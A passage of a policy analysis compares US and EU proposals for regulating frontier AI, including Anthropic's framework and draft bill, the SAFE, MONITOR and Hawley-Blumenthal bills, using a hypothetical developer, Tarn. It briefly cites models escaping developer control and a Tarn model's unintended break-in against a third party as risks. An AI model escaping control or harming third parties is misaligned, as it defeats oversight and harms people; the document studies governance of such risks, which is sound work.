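Anthropic proposes regulating models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, if their developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Tarn-4, at 7.2 × 10^25, would exceed this compute threshold but not ARI's.

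Every six months a developer would publish a report on the risk remaining after its safeguards, covering biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. An independent evaluator would read the full version and publish a review, in which it would have to address whether the redactions were appropriate. This requirement deals with one of Khan's complaints about OpenAI's plan. The developer generally couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns, except for confidential details.

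To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Anthropic accepts that the market for this work is immature and that government evaluators might eventually replace private ones.

The framework gives lawmakers several options for letting an agency block a dangerous model. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. One optional limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under that limit, if Tarn's evaluator approved the filters on Tarn-5 and the agency's staff then broke them in an afternoon, the agency would have to wait for someone else to find the danger.

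On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to lawmakers. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But several of the framework's stronger ideas were missing from the bill.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Developers could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set out in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so help with a nuclear or chemical weapon apparently wouldn't count.

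The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is today.

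Bullock predicted on X that evaluators would compete on price and on how little they bother the developer. The department would have no power to write standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. He said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like in law and promised to revise the preemption wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it wants, so lawmakers may treat a weak draft as a starting point.

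Anthropic had reason to want judges involved, because the Commerce Department took two of its models off the market in June without a hearing. But ARI's 72-hour rule would also bring a judge into a dispute between a developer and a hostile official within days, and it would let the government act while the judge studied the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

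### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and it had become a discussion draft by December 4. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before wide release, and states such as Utah to remain free to add their own rules.

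As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so Marl could seek compensation from Tarn for the break-in.

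The draft would also let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, could grow. Suppose Tarn agreed to no more than double its training compute each year. After two years it could use four times as much. If algorithms also kept doubling in efficiency every 16 months, as Reason Foundation's figure suggests, the effective increase would be about elevenfold:

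2² × 2^(24/16) ≈ 11.3

A limit on computing alone therefore restricts less than it appears to, and a limit on capabilities would require better measurements than anyone has. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

They consider SAFE the strongest of the current bills but criticise its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, most of the duties on developers would begin in July 2028. Until then, officials would have this drastic power but few of the ordinary powers that make it less necessary. A shorter delay would help only if CAISI could hire evaluators in time.

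Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further on release by barring developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Besides restricting Anthropic's models in June, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A licensing law would at least give developers published criteria.

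The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal is older and narrower. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says the bill is meant to give Congress "empirical data" before it settles on permanent rules. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

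Within 360 days, Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team welcomes the bill's attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and notes that even nationalisation is among the options. Hawley nevertheless called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). He is right in one sense. According to Legisletter's summary, release depends on taking part in the programme, but the summary mentions no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully might be free to sell a model that had performed terribly in its evaluation.

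The bill would also place copies of the world's most valuable model weights outside the companies that made them, and the department would have to protect those copies as well as any developer does. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September.

### What each approach takes for granted

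Most of these plans follow one of three patterns. California's law and much of OpenAI's blueprint rely on developers to run the system and disclose what they do. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on licensed private verifiers. ARI's plan, the SAFE draft and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill rely on government examiners. Anthropic's framework combines disclosure with private evaluation. The EU leaves routine work to developers but lets its regulator examine them.

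Disclosure needs the least from government, only an office to receive reports and an attorney general to sue over the worst breaches. It also keeps up with fast progress in one respect, since Tarn can rewrite its framework in a week. But it depends almost entirely on developers being candid. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies warned that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". A legal duty to disclose improves on that, but if Tarn leaves its second virology trial out of its report, the public, the press and the attorney general may all rely on the wrong result, however carefully they read the report.

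Licensed verifiers depend less on developers' candour because they can inspect records themselves. They can also hire specialists at market salaries and, if their licences allow it, change their methods faster than an agency can change a regulation. The government can manage with a small staff, but that staff must be able to recognise a bad verifier. Otherwise the licence will make weak checks look trustworthy, and customers and insurers may become less careful as a result. Licensing may also come too late. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, so companies will choose their auditors before any federal law sets standards for them.

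A second verifier helps only if it works differently from the first. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Suppose the developer's choice misses a certain kind of fault half the time and the assigned one misses it 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 10% of cases:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

If the two verifiers use the same commercial test, they will tend to miss the same faults, and their joint miss rate could be as high as 20%. The second opinion would then add less than it seemed to, or nothing if the assigned verifier caught every fault the other did.

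Government examination relies least on companies' honesty and most on the state's capacity. The proposals differ on what happens if the government doesn't finish in time. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer can release the model anyway, so with a weak CAISI, models would be released untested. Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, a slow office could hold up harmless models as well as dangerous ones. ARI's 30-day limit, with extensions for good cause, is a sensible compromise, but an office that is always short of staff would need an extension every time.

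Government standards can also fall behind when progress is fast. If ARI's regulator revised its standards once a year and developers had another 60 days to update their frameworks, as in the Unicorn story, a framework could reflect standards 14 months old. If automated research compressed a year of today's progress into three months, those standards would be behind by almost five years of progress at today's pace. Officials would at least see the problem in ARI's quarterly filings. Of these proposals, only SAFE would let officials slow development to a speed their testing could match, and they would have to notice the acceleration early to do so.

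### Which jobs belong together?

Testing a model and checking its developer's conduct fit well in one organisation, because both require access to the same systems and people. An examiner who knows that Tarn's tests used to take six weeks and now take two will know what to investigate. It also makes sense for the office that receives urgent incident reports to have the power to issue emergency orders, since passing reports to another office could take days.

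Writing standards and certifying companies against them is a riskier combination. Suppose a regulator requires filters that resist 200 hours of attack, certifies Tarn's, and then learns that a teenager got past them in an hour. If Tarn's tests were honest, the fault may lie in the standard, but the officials who wrote it have a reason to blame the company or the teenager. ARI would have one regulator do both jobs because it would learn from judging frameworks what the next standards should require. That is an advantage, but someone outside the regulator should be able to declare that a standard has failed, and most of the reviews in ARI's nine-year plan come in its later years.

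Advising developers creates a similar conflict. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend safeguards and might later evaluate a new version of the same model. If Tarn had adopted CAISI's suggestions, a bad result would also reflect badly on CAISI's advice. Having separate teams make recommendations and run repeat tests would reduce the problem, though both would still answer to one director.

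Letting one body both receive confidential reports and prosecute developers damages candour more than any other combination of jobs. ARI promises that no developer will face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone", but also wants filings to help determine whether developers follow their frameworks. Suppose Tarn's framework promises that people will review 5% of its agents' code, and its quarterly filing truthfully reports 1.25%. The regulator could punish the broken promise without punishing the disclosure, but Tarn's lawyers would see little difference and might advise the company to count reviews more generously. The filings could instead go to an office that used them only to study trends, while examiners established breaches from their own inspections. ARI's resident teams would make that division practical.

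CAISI faces a similar choice. Developers now share unreleased models with it voluntarily, partly because it can't punish them. If the SAFE draft gave it binding powers, it could demand access, but engineers would become more careful about what they told it. That loss of candor is probably acceptable in tests of the most dangerous abilities, where access matters more. Binding powers are a poor fit for near misses, because officials may never hear about them unless someone volunteers the information.

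All three of the latest bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business. A Commerce Secretary who wants American models to sell abroad will find it awkward to announce that one of them is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety for the industry's sake, and Congress split it in 1974. But Commerce already has CAISI, and a regulator there would be quicker to set up than a new commission, so Congress could begin there and give the regulator a fixed term and its own budget.

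### Jobs left to nobody

OpenAI's blueprint names nobody to receive incident reports or settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic's June framework lets each developer set its own safety standard, subject to an evaluator's criticism. Its October draft also assigns nobody to decide whether the evaluator is competent.

ARI fills most of these gaps but has no independent body to investigate serious incidents. Its regulator would investigate them, even when the regulator's own standards or resident team had contributed to the failure. In the Tarn-6 case, the examiners who had seen the test environment every week would be both witnesses and investigators.

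Few texts assign anyone the job of warning other companies, either. OpenAI would give developers the legal certainty to share what they learn from incidents, and Anthropic would create channels for developers to warn one another about attempts to copy their models through distillation. Both ideas are useful, but they let rivals decide how much to tell one another, and neither reaches a company such as Marl.

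No one is clearly responsible for capable models that took little computing to train, either. The small model distilled from Tarn-4 is below the thresholds in ARI's plan, Anthropic's framework and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. ARI and Anthropic both expect that a capability test may eventually have to replace or supplement the compute threshold, but neither says who would search for such models before a test exists. In the EU, the Commission could designate the distilled model if someone brought it to the Commission's attention.
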